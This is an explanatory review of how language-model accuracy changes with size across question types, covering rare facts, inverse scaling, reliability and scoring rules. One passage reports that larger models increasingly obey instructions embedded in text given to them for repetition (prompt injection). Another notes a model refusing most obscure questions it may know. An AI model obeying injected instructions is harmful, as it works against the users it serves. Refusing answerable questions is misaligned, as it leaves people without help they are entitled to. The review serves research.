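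Mallen and colleagues tested ten models with at least 1.3 billion parameters. Overall accuracy rose with size, but most of the gain came from questions about popular entities. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular entities, GPT-Neo models with 6 and 20 billion parameters scored 15% and 16%, and a late version of GPT-3 scored 19%. They concluded that scaling does little to improve accuracy on rare facts. However, GPT-3 received no worked examples while the other models received 15, so the comparison may understate the benefit of size.

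The flatter PopQA curve on obscure questions seems to conflict with BLOOM's steady improvement on rare facts. Part of the explanation may be that models can guess some PopQA answers. A person's name often suggests a nationality, and "red" is a reasonable guess for a color. Such guesses can raise small models' scores on obscure questions, so scores would rise less with model size than knowledge does. The two studies also define rarity differently, and a fact about a subject whose Wikipedia page gets few visits may still appear in many documents.

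### Rare facts in current models

Neither study covers current models, but a more recent experiment measured the effects of size and rarity together. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from climate change, with about 1.2 million works in the OpenAlex catalogue, to the prevention of school dropout in rural areas, with 32. An automated service checked whether each reference existed and had the right details. The score, from 0 to 1, also took into account the reference's relevance to the topic.

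For 16 ordinary (not mixture-of-experts) models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, the researchers fitted this formula:

score = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

Here P is the parameter count in billions, S is the number of works on the topic, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. The formula gives these scores for the most and least common topics:

| Parameters | Climate change | Rural school dropout |
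|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| 10 billion | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| 100 billion | 0.64 | 0.18 |
| 1 trillion | 0.89 | 0.49 |

Between 10 and 100 billion parameters, the common topic gains 0.35 and the rare one only 0.13. Over the next tenfold increase, the rare topic gains more (0.31 versus 0.25) because the common one is approaching its ceiling. Where performance on rare facts seems not to improve with size, the models may therefore just need to be larger. This would also help explain the flat PopQA curve, since most models in that study had 20 billion parameters or fewer.

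The last row of the table extrapolates beyond the model sizes used for the fit, but a real model's scores came fairly close to it. DeepSeek-V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural school dropout. Smith and colleagues estimated that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to reach 0.90 on the rare topic. The coefficients printed in the paper give about 33 trillion, so the estimate is rough even if the curve continues unchanged.

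The formula accounts for 60% of the variation in scores. Scores differed by up to 0.23 between models of the same size but with different training, and neither size nor topic can explain that gap. The study covers only one kind of fact, and it tested references that the models themselves listed, so famous ones could be overrepresented.

The references that models gave also changed with size. Larger models could recall less famous papers. Among correct references that the researchers could match to the catalogue, the median number of citations was 2,419 for the Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters and 806 for the one with 405 billion. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters gave nine references on political science, and eight of them were the same book with different publication years.

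Accuracy is lower on rare entities in other recent tests too. *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026) scores the factual accuracy of longer answers. GPT-5 scored 0.74 to 0.88 on popular entities and 0.50 to 0.63 on rare ones. The smaller Llama and Qwen models scored about twice as high on popular entities as on rare ones.

The results in *Beyond Questions* (2026) are less uniform. It measured recall, the share of known facts about an entity that a model produces, and precision, the share of a model's statements that are correct. From the least to the most popular third of the entities sampled, recall rose from 0.34 to 0.47 for GPT-5.4 and from 0.35 to 0.47 for DeepSeek V3.2. Precision rose for DeepSeek but fell from 0.69 to 0.62 for GPT-5.4. Meta's Llama 4 Scout had a recall of about 0.09 at every level of popularity.

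A model can also score low on rare facts because it declines to answer. Li suspects this of Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion parameters but scores like a model of about 18 billion. Refusals also affect comparisons between generations. Claude Sonnet 4 refused to answer 85% of one group of obscure questions, while the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 15%. The newer model scored 21.5 points lower across the whole test, though it may well know as much.

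A model that tries to answer a question and gets it wrong may still have encoded the fact. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* counts a fact as encoded if the model can supply it when shown the Wikipedia passage that leads up to it. By this measure, Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of facts from popular pages and 94.5% of those from rarely visited ones. Without reasoning, however, it could answer ordinary questions on only 63.3% of the encoded rare facts, compared with 84.6% of the encoded popular ones. For this model, most of the gap between popular and rare facts came from trouble recalling facts it had encoded.

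Smaller models more often lack the fact. As Gemma 3 grew from 1 to 27 billion parameters, the share of facts that it had not encoded and could not work out fell from 85% to 23%. The share that it had encoded but could not recall tended to grow, reaching as much as 40% when the model answered without reasoning. Added size may improve storage well before it improves answers. All these facts come from Wikipedia, which developers probably include in their training text, so the high rates of encoding may not extend to more obscure facts, such as those in the literature on rural school dropout.

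### Supplying the missing document

Retrieval means searching a collection of documents for relevant passages and adding them to the prompt. The model can then read the answer instead of recalling it, which should weaken the effect of rarity. Kandpal and colleagues gave GPT-Neo models the Wikipedia passage containing the answer to each question. Accuracy rose sharply, most of all for rare facts, and the models now did better on rare facts than on common ones. People show the same pattern when they have the text.

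Giving the models the three best matches from a standard keyword search improved their accuracy at every level of rarity, especially on rare facts. But the search was somewhat less likely to find the right passage for rare facts, so some of the models' disadvantage on these facts remained.

Retrieval can also make up for a large difference in model size. On the 4,000 least popular PopQA questions, a GPT-Neo model with 2.7 billion parameters and one retrieved paragraph outperformed GPT-3 running without retrieval. On popular entities, however, a misleading paragraph could turn a large model's correct answer into a wrong one. Mallen and colleagues therefore tried retrieving only for less popular entities, which improved PopQA results by up to 10% and halved the cost of running GPT-3.

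These retrieval experiments used models from 2022 or earlier, and newer models may be harder to mislead. But the basic effect fits other evidence, including the finding that model size helped Macaw less when its questions came with science text.

### Easy and hard questions

Rarity is one reason why questions within a category respond differently to model size, and difficulty may be another. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, studied multiple-choice tests on which accuracy stays flat over a wide range of models and then rises sharply. They asked whether easy and hard questions follow opposite trends over the range where overall accuracy is flat.

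They ran 56 models on MMLU and scored each answer as

score = −(1 − p)²

where p is the probability of the correct option as a share of the total for all the options. A model that is certain of the right answer scores 0, and one that gives it no probability scores −1. Unlike accuracy, this score changes even when the model's top choice does not.

Wu and Lo measured a question's difficulty by averaging its scores across all models trained with less compute than the level where accuracy starts to rise sharply. For MMLU, they placed that level by eye at about 3 × 10²² operations, a tenth of what GPT-3 used. They then sorted the 14,042 questions from easiest to hardest and divided them into ten equal groups.

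On the hardest questions, scores fell and then rose as training compute grew, a pattern called U-shaped scaling. On the easiest questions, scores rose and fell in an inverted U, then rose again. The two patterns roughly cancelled out until scores on the easy questions started their second rise, at about the point where overall accuracy began to rise sharply.

A made-up example shows how this works. Suppose a four-option test consists of equal numbers of easy and hard questions:

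| Model | Easy questions | Hard questions | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 35% | 15% | 25% |
| Medium | 42% | 8% | 25% |
| Large | 36% | 14% | 25% |
| Very large | 60% | 30% | 45% |

The first three models score at chance level overall. From small to medium, the score rises 7 points on easy questions and falls 7 on hard ones, and the next increase in size nearly reverses both changes. The overall score starts to rise only when both groups improve together.

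Wu and Lo plot results against training compute and combine many model families, so their curves do not isolate the effect of model size. To isolate it, they give examples from Pythia, a family whose models were all trained on the same text in the same order. One easy question asks which of four foods people make from cacao seeds. The probability of "chocolate" was 37% for the model with 70 million parameters, 71% for the one with 160 million and 32% for the one with 1 billion. On a hard question about a test's pass mark, the probability of the right answer fell from 17% to 4% and then rose to 8% across the same three models. But these examples were selected, and a few of the 14,042 questions would show such patterns by chance.

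The proposed explanation for the hard questions is that they contain a tempting wrong answer, which somewhat larger models find before they learn to reject it. For the easy questions, Wu and Lo point to double descent, in which a neural network's errors fall as it grows, then rise, then fall again. Neither explanation comes from an experiment that changed the questions or the training.

The pattern appeared to varying degrees on six tests, including sets of arithmetic and Persian-language questions. It did not appear on ARC, HellaSwag, or a test of story comprehension. Most groups of questions on those three tests improved steadily, though the easiest and hardest groups in ARC and HellaSwag stayed flat. Cancellation may therefore explain a flat average on some tests, but changes on easy and hard questions do not always cancel out.

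### Why two tests with one label can disagree

A category's slope depends on which questions its test includes. Suppose two tests of scholarly references use only the two topics in the earlier table. One draws 80% of its questions from climate change and 20% from rural school dropout, and the other reverses those shares. By Smith and colleagues' fitted formula, going from 10 to 100 billion parameters raises the score by 0.31 on the first test and 0.17 on the second. Going from 100 billion to 1 trillion raises it by 0.26 and 0.30. The benefit of size therefore shrinks on the first test and grows on the second, even though both tests could carry the same category label.

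A similar difference in rarity may explain why DeepSeek-V4 Pro's lead over Flash was much smaller on TriviaQA than on SimpleQA-Verified. Most TriviaQA questions are about facts with 100 to 100,000 relevant documents in a typical training collection, and large models already answer most of these questions correctly.

Questions labeled "entity" also vary widely in difficulty. In PopQA, models had high accuracy on questions about a place's country at every level of popularity, probably because they can guess the answer from the place's name. Their accuracy on questions about a film's director was lower, and rose with both popularity and model size. On an entity test with many country questions, small models would therefore score higher, and accuracy would improve less with size.

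Even two facts about one famous entity can differ in rarity. Li compared questions whose answer is a name with questions that ask for a founding or opening year. On average, models got 30% of the names and 26% of the years right for obscure entities, and 73% and 47% for the most prominent ones. Accuracy rises much more with prominence for names than for years because texts that mention a famous bridge repeat its name but seldom say when it opened.

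### Can sorting by difficulty create the curves?

Researchers can measure rarity without looking at any model's answers, but Wu and Lo used the models' answers to group questions by difficulty. Grouping them this way could produce opposite curves even if all the questions were equally hard.

If ten small models guess at random on a four-option test, some questions will by luck get several correct guesses and others none. If a researcher then sorts the questions by how many of the ten models got them right, the "easiest" tenth will have an accuracy of about 50% and the "hardest" tenth about 4%. An eleventh model that also guesses will score about 25% on both. Because of this effect, called regression to the mean, a chart would show accuracy falling on the easy questions and rising on the hard ones, even though all eleven models were guessing.

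Real models do not guess independently, which could complicate the effect. If medium-sized models share a bias, such as favoring one letter, their common answers will strongly influence which questions are sorted as "easy" or "hard". Their scores would then be especially high on the "easy" questions and especially low on the "hard" ones, while the smallest models, with different biases, would score closer to the average on both. Together with regression to the mean in larger models, this would produce an inverted U on the "easy" questions and a U on the "hard" ones.

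Wu and Lo group the questions using only models below the take-off point, so the larger models' improvement cannot result from their own influence on the grouping. But the opposite trends appear mostly below that point, where the same models both define the groups and supply the scores. Grouping the questions with half of the small models and plotting only the other half's scores would be a better test, especially if no model family appeared in both halves.

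Wu and Lo repeated the analysis with other scoring rules, and part of the pattern disappeared. When they sorted and scored questions by accuracy, the easy ones still showed an inverted U, but the hard ones no longer showed a clear U. Accuracy on the hardest groups fell to nearly zero and stayed there. Wu and Lo plausibly attribute this to tempting wrong answers, but sorting by accuracy would also push small models' scores on those groups toward zero. When they used the raw probability of the correct option instead of its share among the options, no group got worse with scale on the arithmetic or Persian tests.

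The lack of a pattern on ARC and HellaSwag is also inconclusive. Accuracy on those tests improves steadily even among small models, so the sorting probably reflects real differences in difficulty. It reflects more luck and more tendencies the models share on tests where small models score near chance. Opposite curves would then appear mainly on tests where accuracy is flat among small models, which is where Wu and Lo found them.

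Sorting questions by models' answers can also hide declines in accuracy as models grow. Li's test has seven tiers of obscurity, set mainly by six reference models of increasing capability. A question belongs to a tier if that tier's reference model answers it correctly and the next weaker one does not. Li dropped the roughly 15% of questions that a weaker reference model got right and a stronger one got wrong. Those questions are the most likely to show a decline with size, so the steady rise in this test comes partly from how Li chose the questions.

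The tiers still differ greatly in slope:

| Tier, from most familiar to most obscure | Points gained per tenfold increase in parameters |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7.2 |
| 2 | 14.4 |
| 3 | 27.5 |
| 4 | 29.7 |
| 5 | 22.4 |
| 6 | 7.7 |
| 7 | 2.2 |

These slopes average 15.9, the same as the slope of the total score, which closely follows a straight line. No tier's slope is within a point of that average. Most models already answer the questions in the first tier correctly, and hardly any correctly answer those in the last.

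Selection is a smaller problem for these slopes than for Wu and Lo's curves, because only five of the 93 models used to calculate the slopes were also used to define the tiers. The tiers also correlate with an outside measure of fame. Among questions about computer scientists, the scientists' median citation count falls from 6,859 in the third tier to 325 in the seventh.

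## Question sets built to find cases where larger models do worse

Some researchers have searched for questions on which larger models do worse, a pattern called inverse scaling. They write candidate questions, test them on models of several sizes, and keep the ones where scores fall as size increases. This method can show that such questions exist but not how common they are, because the researchers discard the questions on which larger models do better.

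*Inverse Scaling* describes the best-known search, a public contest called the Inverse Scaling Prize. Of the 99 submissions, 11 won prizes. This does not mean that 11% of question types get worse with size, because entrants had to include results from GPT-3 models and sent in their most promising finds. To guard against flukes, the organizers required at least 300 examples per task, had people check the answers, and ran the entries on unreleased models that the entrants could not have tried.

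### Questions containing "not"

One of the winners, NeQA, consists of ordinary multiple-choice questions with a "not" inserted. For example, one question asks what a beagle is not a type of, and the options are "dog" and "pigeon". *Beyond Positive Scaling* (Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2023) expanded it to 1,718 two-option questions with several kinds of negation, including "isn't", "cannot" and "unable". Random guessing would score 50% on average.

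The experiments used only 100 of these questions, drawn from groups in which accuracy on the original version, without the negation, clearly rose with model size. This choice made the effect easier to see, but also larger than it would be across the whole set.

Zhang and colleagues explain the results by splitting the task into two skills. Let p be the probability that a model would answer the original question correctly, and q the probability that it switches its answer when the question is negated. With two options, the right answer to the negated question is the wrong answer to the original. A model can therefore succeed in two ways. It can know the original answer and switch, with probability pq, or it can have the original answer wrong and fail to switch, with probability (1 − p)(1 − q). If the two skills are independent, then

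accuracy = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

With q at 0.1, raising p from 0.6 to 0.9 lowers accuracy from 42% to 18%, because the model gets better at the original question and keeps giving the answer to it. When p and q are both 0.9, accuracy is 82%.

Rearranging the formula shows where the direction changes:

accuracy = (1 − q) + (2q − 1)p

Better question answering (a higher p) lowers the score when q is below 0.5 and raises it when q is above 0.5. If p rises steadily with model size and q jumps from below 0.5 to above it, the score follows a U-shaped curve. Only the fall is visible if the jump happens at a size above the largest model tested, and only the rise is visible if it happens below the smallest.

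Zhang and colleagues measured the two skills separately. Across four sizes of GPT-3, accuracy on the original questions rose from 44% to 47%, 61% and 76%. To measure negation skill, they tested whether a model could tell a question from its negated version. In a second series of GPT-3 models, which OpenAI had trained further to follow people's wishes, the negation score was about 50% up to the largest size, davinci, and then jumped to 95% and 99% in two later versions of davinci. Because guessing gives 50% on this test, they rescaled the score to a value q that is 0 at 50% and 1 at 100%. A score of 55% gives a q of 0.1, and a model needs 75% to reach the turning point.

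The published scores allow a check of the formula:

| Model | Original questions | Negation test | NeQA accuracy by the formula | NeQA accuracy measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci | 88% | 51% | 14% | 31% |
| davinci, version 2 | 94% | 95% | 85% | 56% |
| davinci, version 3 | 95% | 99% | 93% | 71% |

The formula predicts the right direction but too large a change. Noticing that two questions differ is probably easier than using the difference to pick an answer. The formula fails for the second-largest model in the original GPT-3 series, whose 22% score on the negation test gives a negative q. Zhang and colleagues offer the split to explain the curves' shapes and do not claim that it predicts exact scores. The recovery in this table also comes from later versions of one model, so it may be due more to training than to size.

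The wording of the prompt changed the trend too:

| Prompt | GPT-3, four sizes | Cohere, four sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 54, 54, 36, 33 | 44, 44, 38, 38 |
| Question and a hint | 55, 47, 35, 51 | 40, 39, 44, 43 |
| Worked examples | 51, 55, 51, 22 | 51, 52, 8, 8 |
| Worked examples with reasoning | 48, 48, 53, 65 | 47, 47, 75, 75 |

Worked examples without reasoning made the largest models worse. Cohere's two largest models scored 8%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, so they were almost always giving the answer to the original question. When the examples also spelled out the reasoning, the same two models scored 75%.

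With 100 questions, each score has a margin of error of up to 10 points, and some of the reported trends are smaller. Zhang and colleagues describe Cohere's scores as U-shaped when the prompt included a hint, though they vary by only 5 points. They also describe the scores of a fourth family, Jurassic, as rising when the prompt included reasoning, but those scores were 49%, 53% and 51%.

A training experiment gives better evidence about the cause. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 models of several sizes on film-review sentences, each followed by a statement that the review did or did not suggest the film was good or bad. When 0.01% of the statements contained "not", accuracy on negated test sentences fell as model size increased. At 0.1% it fell and then rose, and at 1% it rose. Accuracy on sentences without negation rose with size in every case. Whether size helps with a kind of question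 can therefore depend on how often the training text contains examples of it.

### TruthfulQA, the prize tasks and later models

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), an earlier test of 817 questions that each invite a common misconception, had already made inverse scaling well known. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model tested gave a vague answer about glass and reflections, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck.

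| GPT-3 size | True answers | Informative answers | Both true and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% |
| 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 86.3% | 19.3% |
| 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 95.5% | 19.3% |
| 175 billion | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |

The first column of scores shows the well-known decline with model size, but the test counts "I have no comment" as a true answer. Small models gave more answers with little content, so they made fewer false statements. The share of answers that were both true and informative rose slightly between the smallest and largest models.

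How Lin and colleagues chose the questions also affected the trend. They tested their first batch on the largest GPT-3 and dropped the questions it consistently got right, which left 437. This kind of filtering can create inverse scaling even when the models are equally accurate. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, with 36 in common. If a researcher drops all 60 that the larger model gets right, the larger model scores zero on the remaining 40, while the smaller one gets 24 right, or 60%.

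On the other 380 questions, which did not go through this filter, the average truth score fell from 0.378 for the smallest GPT-3 to 0.284 for the largest, compared with 0.330 to 0.209 on the whole test. Truthfulness also fell with size in GPT-Neo/J, a family that had not been used for filtering. The filter seems to have exaggerated a real decline. When Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question so that it no longer involved a misconception, truthfulness rose with size in every family.

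In three newer model families, scores on a multiple-choice version of the test rose again among the largest models, though slowly. Anthropic had trained one of these families to behave as if its prompt always asked for helpful and honest answers. Without that training, its scores still fell with size.

*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested all 11 prize tasks on Google's PaLM models, the largest of which had 540 billion parameters and about five times the training compute of any model in the contest. As model size increased, scores still fell on four tasks, fell and then rose on six, and rose throughout on one. With one worked example in the prompt, scores on the four declining tasks either became U-shaped or flat.

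Performance that follows a U-shaped curve as models grow does not always recover fully. On NeQA, the larger PaLM models still did worse than the small ones. The prize organizers received results on five tasks for OpenAI's GPT-4, whose size is not public. It was nearly perfect on two of them, but on Memo Trap, which asks for a familiar saying with an altered ending, it scored below chance and below every GPT-3 model.

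Performance can also improve with scale and then decline. The Prompt Injection task asks models to repeat or capitalize sentences without obeying any instructions inside them. Performance on this task improved up to about 10²¹ operations of training compute and then declined, because larger models became better at following the instructions they were supposed to ignore.

Some of the sharpest changes in accuracy with model size are weak evidence of a change in skill. In Modus Tollens, a test of logical deduction, accuracy dropped from near 100% in small models to near 0% in large ones. The correct answer to every question was "Yes", so a shift in a model's preference from "Yes" to "No" would be enough to produce the drop.

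### More correct answers and fewer refusals

Accuracy can rise while a model becomes harder to rely on. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert et al., *Nature*, 2024) examined whether models in several families have trouble with the same questions as people, how often they avoid answering, and how much the wording of a prompt matters. Questions that people found easy were also easier for the models, but making models larger and training them to follow instructions did not produce a range of easy questions on which users could safely trust them.

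Andreas Kaltenbrunner, a researcher at the Universitat Oberta de Catalunya, summarized the findings for Science Media Centre Spain. He wrote that larger and more extensively trained models tend to do better on difficult tasks but are less reliable on simple ones, and that they tend to give plausible wrong answers where others would avoid the question. José Hernández-Orallo, one of the study's researchers, says in Universitat Politècnica de València's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable* that this matters because people's sense of what is difficult is a poor guide to where a model will fail.

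A larger model can be more accurate but less reliable when it does answer. Suppose a small model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and declines the other 40, while a larger one answers 60 correctly, gets 35 wrong and declines 5. The larger model's accuracy is 20 points higher, but 37% of the answers it gives are wrong, compared with 33% for the small model. On a test like TruthfulQA, which gives credit for declining, the small model would score 80 and the larger one 65.

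The study examined the combined effect of size and instruction training, so it does not show what extra parameters alone would do. In a follow-up document, Zhou and colleagues collected dozens of examples of the same problems in newer models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. These anecdotes cannot show how often the problems occur.

### Image questions and thousands of comparisons

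Researchers can also look for declines on ordinary tests. In *On the Limits of Scale*, Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026) tested 19 vision-language models, which answer questions about images. The models came from four families, and the researchers compared every pair of sizes within each family on every subtask with at least 20 questions across eight benchmarks. One benchmark, MMMU, has university-level questions in subjects such as organic chemistry and accounting.

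In each pair, the smaller model's net advantage is the number of questions that only it got right minus the number that only the larger model got right. A net advantage of at least 5 counted as a reversal. There were 375 reversals in 10,434 comparisons (3.6%), of which 115 were on MMMU, out of 5,076 comparisons there.

A net advantage of 5 questions can easily arise by chance. If two equally good models disagree on 30 questions, the smaller one will be ahead by at least 5 about 18% of the time. The same threshold is also a gap of 25 percentage points in a subtask with 20 questions, but less than half a point in one with 1,109.

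A sign test accounts for chance by calculating how often a fair coin would favor the smaller model at least as strongly on the questions where the two models disagree. In the MMMU subject of AI content detection, for example, the Qwen3-VL model with 2 billion parameters beat the one with 4 billion by 30 points on 20 questions. Only the smaller model was right on nine questions, and only the larger one on three. A fair coin would favor the smaller model at least this strongly 7.3% of the time, so even this 30-point gap is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

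With thousands of comparisons, many will pass a 5% test by chance. Saxena and colleagues therefore also applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which requires stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows. It aims to keep false positives to about 5% of the results that pass.

| Requirement | Reversals that meet it |
|---|---|
| Net advantage of at least 5 | 375 |
| Sign test at 5%, uncorrected | 133 |
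| Corrected for the 375 reported reversals | 54 |
| Corrected for all 10,434 comparisons | 16 |

The last row is the fairest, because the researchers found the 375 reversals by looking through all 10,434 comparisons. None of the 16 reversals that pass the corrected cutoff is from MMMU. All 16 have a net advantage of at least 16, which only three MMMU reversals reach. The strongest of those three is in electrical circuits, where the smaller model won 24 disagreements and lost 7. If each disagreement were a coin flip, the smaller model would win at least 24 of the 31 about 0.17% of the time, which is above the cutoff of about 0.008%.

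Saxena and colleagues also tested some MMMU subjects on two separate sets of questions, so a reversal on one set can be checked against the other. On 29 questions about the mechanics of materials, InternVL3.5's accuracy fell from 62.1% for the model with 38 billion parameters to 27.6% for the one with 241 billion. The smaller model was correct on all ten questions that only one of the two answered correctly. On the larger set of 364 questions in the same subject, this pair does not appear among the reversals.

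When the sign tests are recomputed from the published counts, nine of the 16 surviving cases come from BLINK, a test of visual perception, four from MMT-Bench, a broad collection of visual tasks, two from ScienceQA and one from MME, a set of yes/no questions about images. The cases are not all independent, because several share the same larger model and subtask. Four of them compare different small InternVL3.5 models with the same mixture-of-experts model on BLINK questions about which of four images is a real photograph. In a rerun, the 2-billion-parameter model scored 23.5%, no better than the 25% expected from guessing. The mixture-of-experts model scored 2.3%, so far below chance that it must have had some systematic problem with the task.

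The other remaining cases look like real differences between released models. On ScienceQA's questions about basic economics, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 scored 39 points below the 4-billion-parameter version, although both use the same image-processing component. On BLINK's jigsaw puzzles, the 8-billion-parameter Molmo 2 trailed the 4-billion-parameter version by 21 points, and it still trailed when the researchers reversed the order of the options. The models may also differ in training data and fine-tuning, so size is not necessarily the cause.

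Prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning removed most of the reversals. On MMMU's larger question set, only 8 of the 105 reversals still met the threshold, and in 41 the larger model moved ahead by at least 5 questions. Reversals in visual perception persisted more often, with 40 of 95 remaining on BLINK.

This study can indicate how common declines are, at least on these benchmarks, which a search for special questions cannot do. Saxena and colleagues ran the same corrected test in both directions, and the larger model had a significant advantage in 2,478 comparisons, against 16 for the smaller one. Reversals were also rarer when the gap in size was wide. When the smallest and largest models of each family were compared, the smaller one was ahead by at least 5 questions in 9 of 666 comparisons. This count excludes Molmo 2, which has only two sizes.

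## Theory: how uneven parts can add up to a smooth total

Performance rarely declined significantly with model size in those image tests, and most question categories in other studies also improve, though at different rates and over different size ranges. Researchers have offered several explanations for how these uneven trends can produce a smooth total. One is that models learn skills in sudden steps, which average out. Another is that the scoring rule, rather than the model, produces many of the jumps. A third uses the number of facts a parameter can hold to try to explain why some categories keep improving after others level off.

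### Steps that average out

Suppose a test has ten types of question in equal numbers, and a model answers all the questions of a type correctly if it has reached a threshold size for that type, and none otherwise. Let the thresholds be 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 billion parameters, which are almost evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. Models with 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters then score 10%, 40%, 70% and 100%. The total rises steadily, by 30 points per tenfold increase in size, although no single type improves gradually.

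The result depends on how the thresholds are spaced. With one threshold at 0.1 billion parameters, six between 1 and 10 billion, and three between 10 and 100 billion, the same four models score 10%, 10%, 70% and 100%. A category could therefore improve smoothly because its skills' thresholds are spread out, or jump because they are close together.

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed a reason for the spread. They assume that knowledge and skills come in discrete units, called quanta, and that a model has either learned a unit or not. (The name has nothing to do with the quantization that compresses models.) Models learn the most frequently useful units first, and the usefulness of later units falls off as a power law. The k-th unit helps with a share of predictions

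pₖ ∝ k^−(α+1)

where α is a positive constant. If each unit takes up c parameters, a model with N parameters has room for n ≈ N/c units. The remaining avoidable loss comes from predictions that need units beyond the n-th, and adding up their shares gives

avoidable loss ∝ n^−α ∝ N^−α

This has the same form as the parameter term in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula. Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.083 in the Pythia family, so a tenfold increase in model size cuts the loss by about 17%.

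A test score can rise unevenly even when the loss falls smoothly. In this model, the k-th unit becomes available when N reaches k × c, so the units ranked 100th, 1,000th and 10,000th become available at sizes ten times apart. Scores on a test that draws evenly on those three units will rise steadily with log N. But if a test draws equally on all of the first 10,000 units, a model with a tenth of the necessary parameters would score 10% and a full-sized one 100%, so most of the gain would come in the last tenfold increase in size.

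Michaud and colleagues demonstrated the mechanism on an artificial task with 500 subtasks, some of which appeared far more often than others. In each subtask, the network had to determine whether three specific positions in a string of 100 zeros and ones contained an odd or even number of ones. As the networks grew from 10 to 500 neurons, the average loss fell smoothly. On each subtask, networks failed below a rough size threshold and succeeded above it, and more common subtasks generally had lower thresholds. The experiment shows that the mechanism can work, but the researchers had built the separate skills and their frequencies into the task.

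The evidence from real text is weaker. When Michaud and colleagues tracked the Pythia models' loss on single tokens, it sometimes dropped sharply at one model size but more often improved at several. Their theory can accommodate this by assuming that most predictions draw on several units, but that makes it hard to refute, since some combination of steps will fit almost any rising performance curve. They call discreteness probably their riskiest assumption and accept that a smooth underlying process might be the simpler explanation. Some of the sharp drops could also be noise, because they had only one training run per size.

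*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) keeps the discrete skills but changes how they develop during training. Its "Domino" model predicts that loss falls at the same rate with model size as with training steps, whereas the quantization model predicts a faster fall with size. The Domino version seems closer to published results. But if the k-th skill is used 1/k as often as the first, both models predict no improvement with size, which clearly disagrees with observation.

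Li's seven-tier test of obscure facts is the closest real example of steps adding up to a line. Li describes each tier as an S-shaped curve centered on a different model size. The spacing of these curves depends partly on the test's design, because five open models with 0.5, 7.6, 32, 235 and about 1,000 billion parameters define the tier boundaries, and every tier counts equally toward the total. Reference models closer in size would have produced different tiers, and perhaps a curved total.

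Training models at closely spaced sizes, with several runs at each, would be a good test of this explanation. If questions that need only one skill still improved gradually in every run, the steps would not be real. A category where performance truly declines as models grow is evidence against the simple version, in which a larger model has every unit that a smaller one has.

### Scoring rules that change the curve

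Exact-match scoring gives credit only if every token of the answer is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets all m tokens right with probability pᵐ. In this table, the error rate per token halves from each row to the next:

| Accuracy per token | Five-token answers exactly right | Ten-token answers exactly right | Average number of wrong tokens in five |
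|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.03% | almost 0% | 4 |
| 60% | 8% | 0.6% | 2 |
| 80% | 33% | 11% | 1 |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 0.5 |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 0.25 |

The exact-match score stays near zero at first and then climbs quickly, and the climb starts later when answers are longer. Two categories could therefore have different curves just because one has longer answers.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that scoring of this kind causes most of the reported sudden jumps. When they scored GPT-3 models' answers to arithmetic problems by the number of token edits needed to correct each answer, instead of by exact match, the jumps turned into gradual improvement. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, over 92% of the reported jumps involved either exact match or multiple-choice accuracy.

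Small tests make the problem worse. A model that gets 0.03% of answers exactly right, or about one in 3,000, will usually score zero on a test of a few hundred questions. When Schaeffer and colleagues generated more arithmetic problems, even the smallest models scored above chance.

They acknowledge that errors are not independent. A model that has correctly written "Johann Sebastian" will almost always add "Bach", so exact-match scores on names probably curve less than the table suggests.

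Multiple choice has a cutoff too. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes the general case, in which an underlying score improves steadily but the test records only whether it has passed a cutoff. For multiple choice, that score could be the margin, which is the log-probability of the right option minus that of the most probable wrong one, and the cutoff would be zero.

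How sharply accuracy rises then depends on how similar the questions are. Suppose the average margin goes from −1 to 1 as a model grows tenfold, and the margins of individual questions follow a bell curve around it. With a standard deviation of 2, accuracy rises from 31% to 69%. With a standard deviation of 0.5, it rises from 2% to 98%. Accuracy can therefore jump in a category of very similar questions while climbing gradually in a more varied one, even if the average margin improves equally in both.

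Some jumps remain under continuous scores, so scoring rules cannot be the cause of every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) re-scored MMLU and C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions, using the probability of the right option. The scores still began to rise only after training loss had fallen below a certain level. With Wu and Lo's continuous score, performance rose smoothly on Persian questions but still rose sharply on MMLU and arithmetic. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures, such as word length and vocabulary, though these do not measure question answering.

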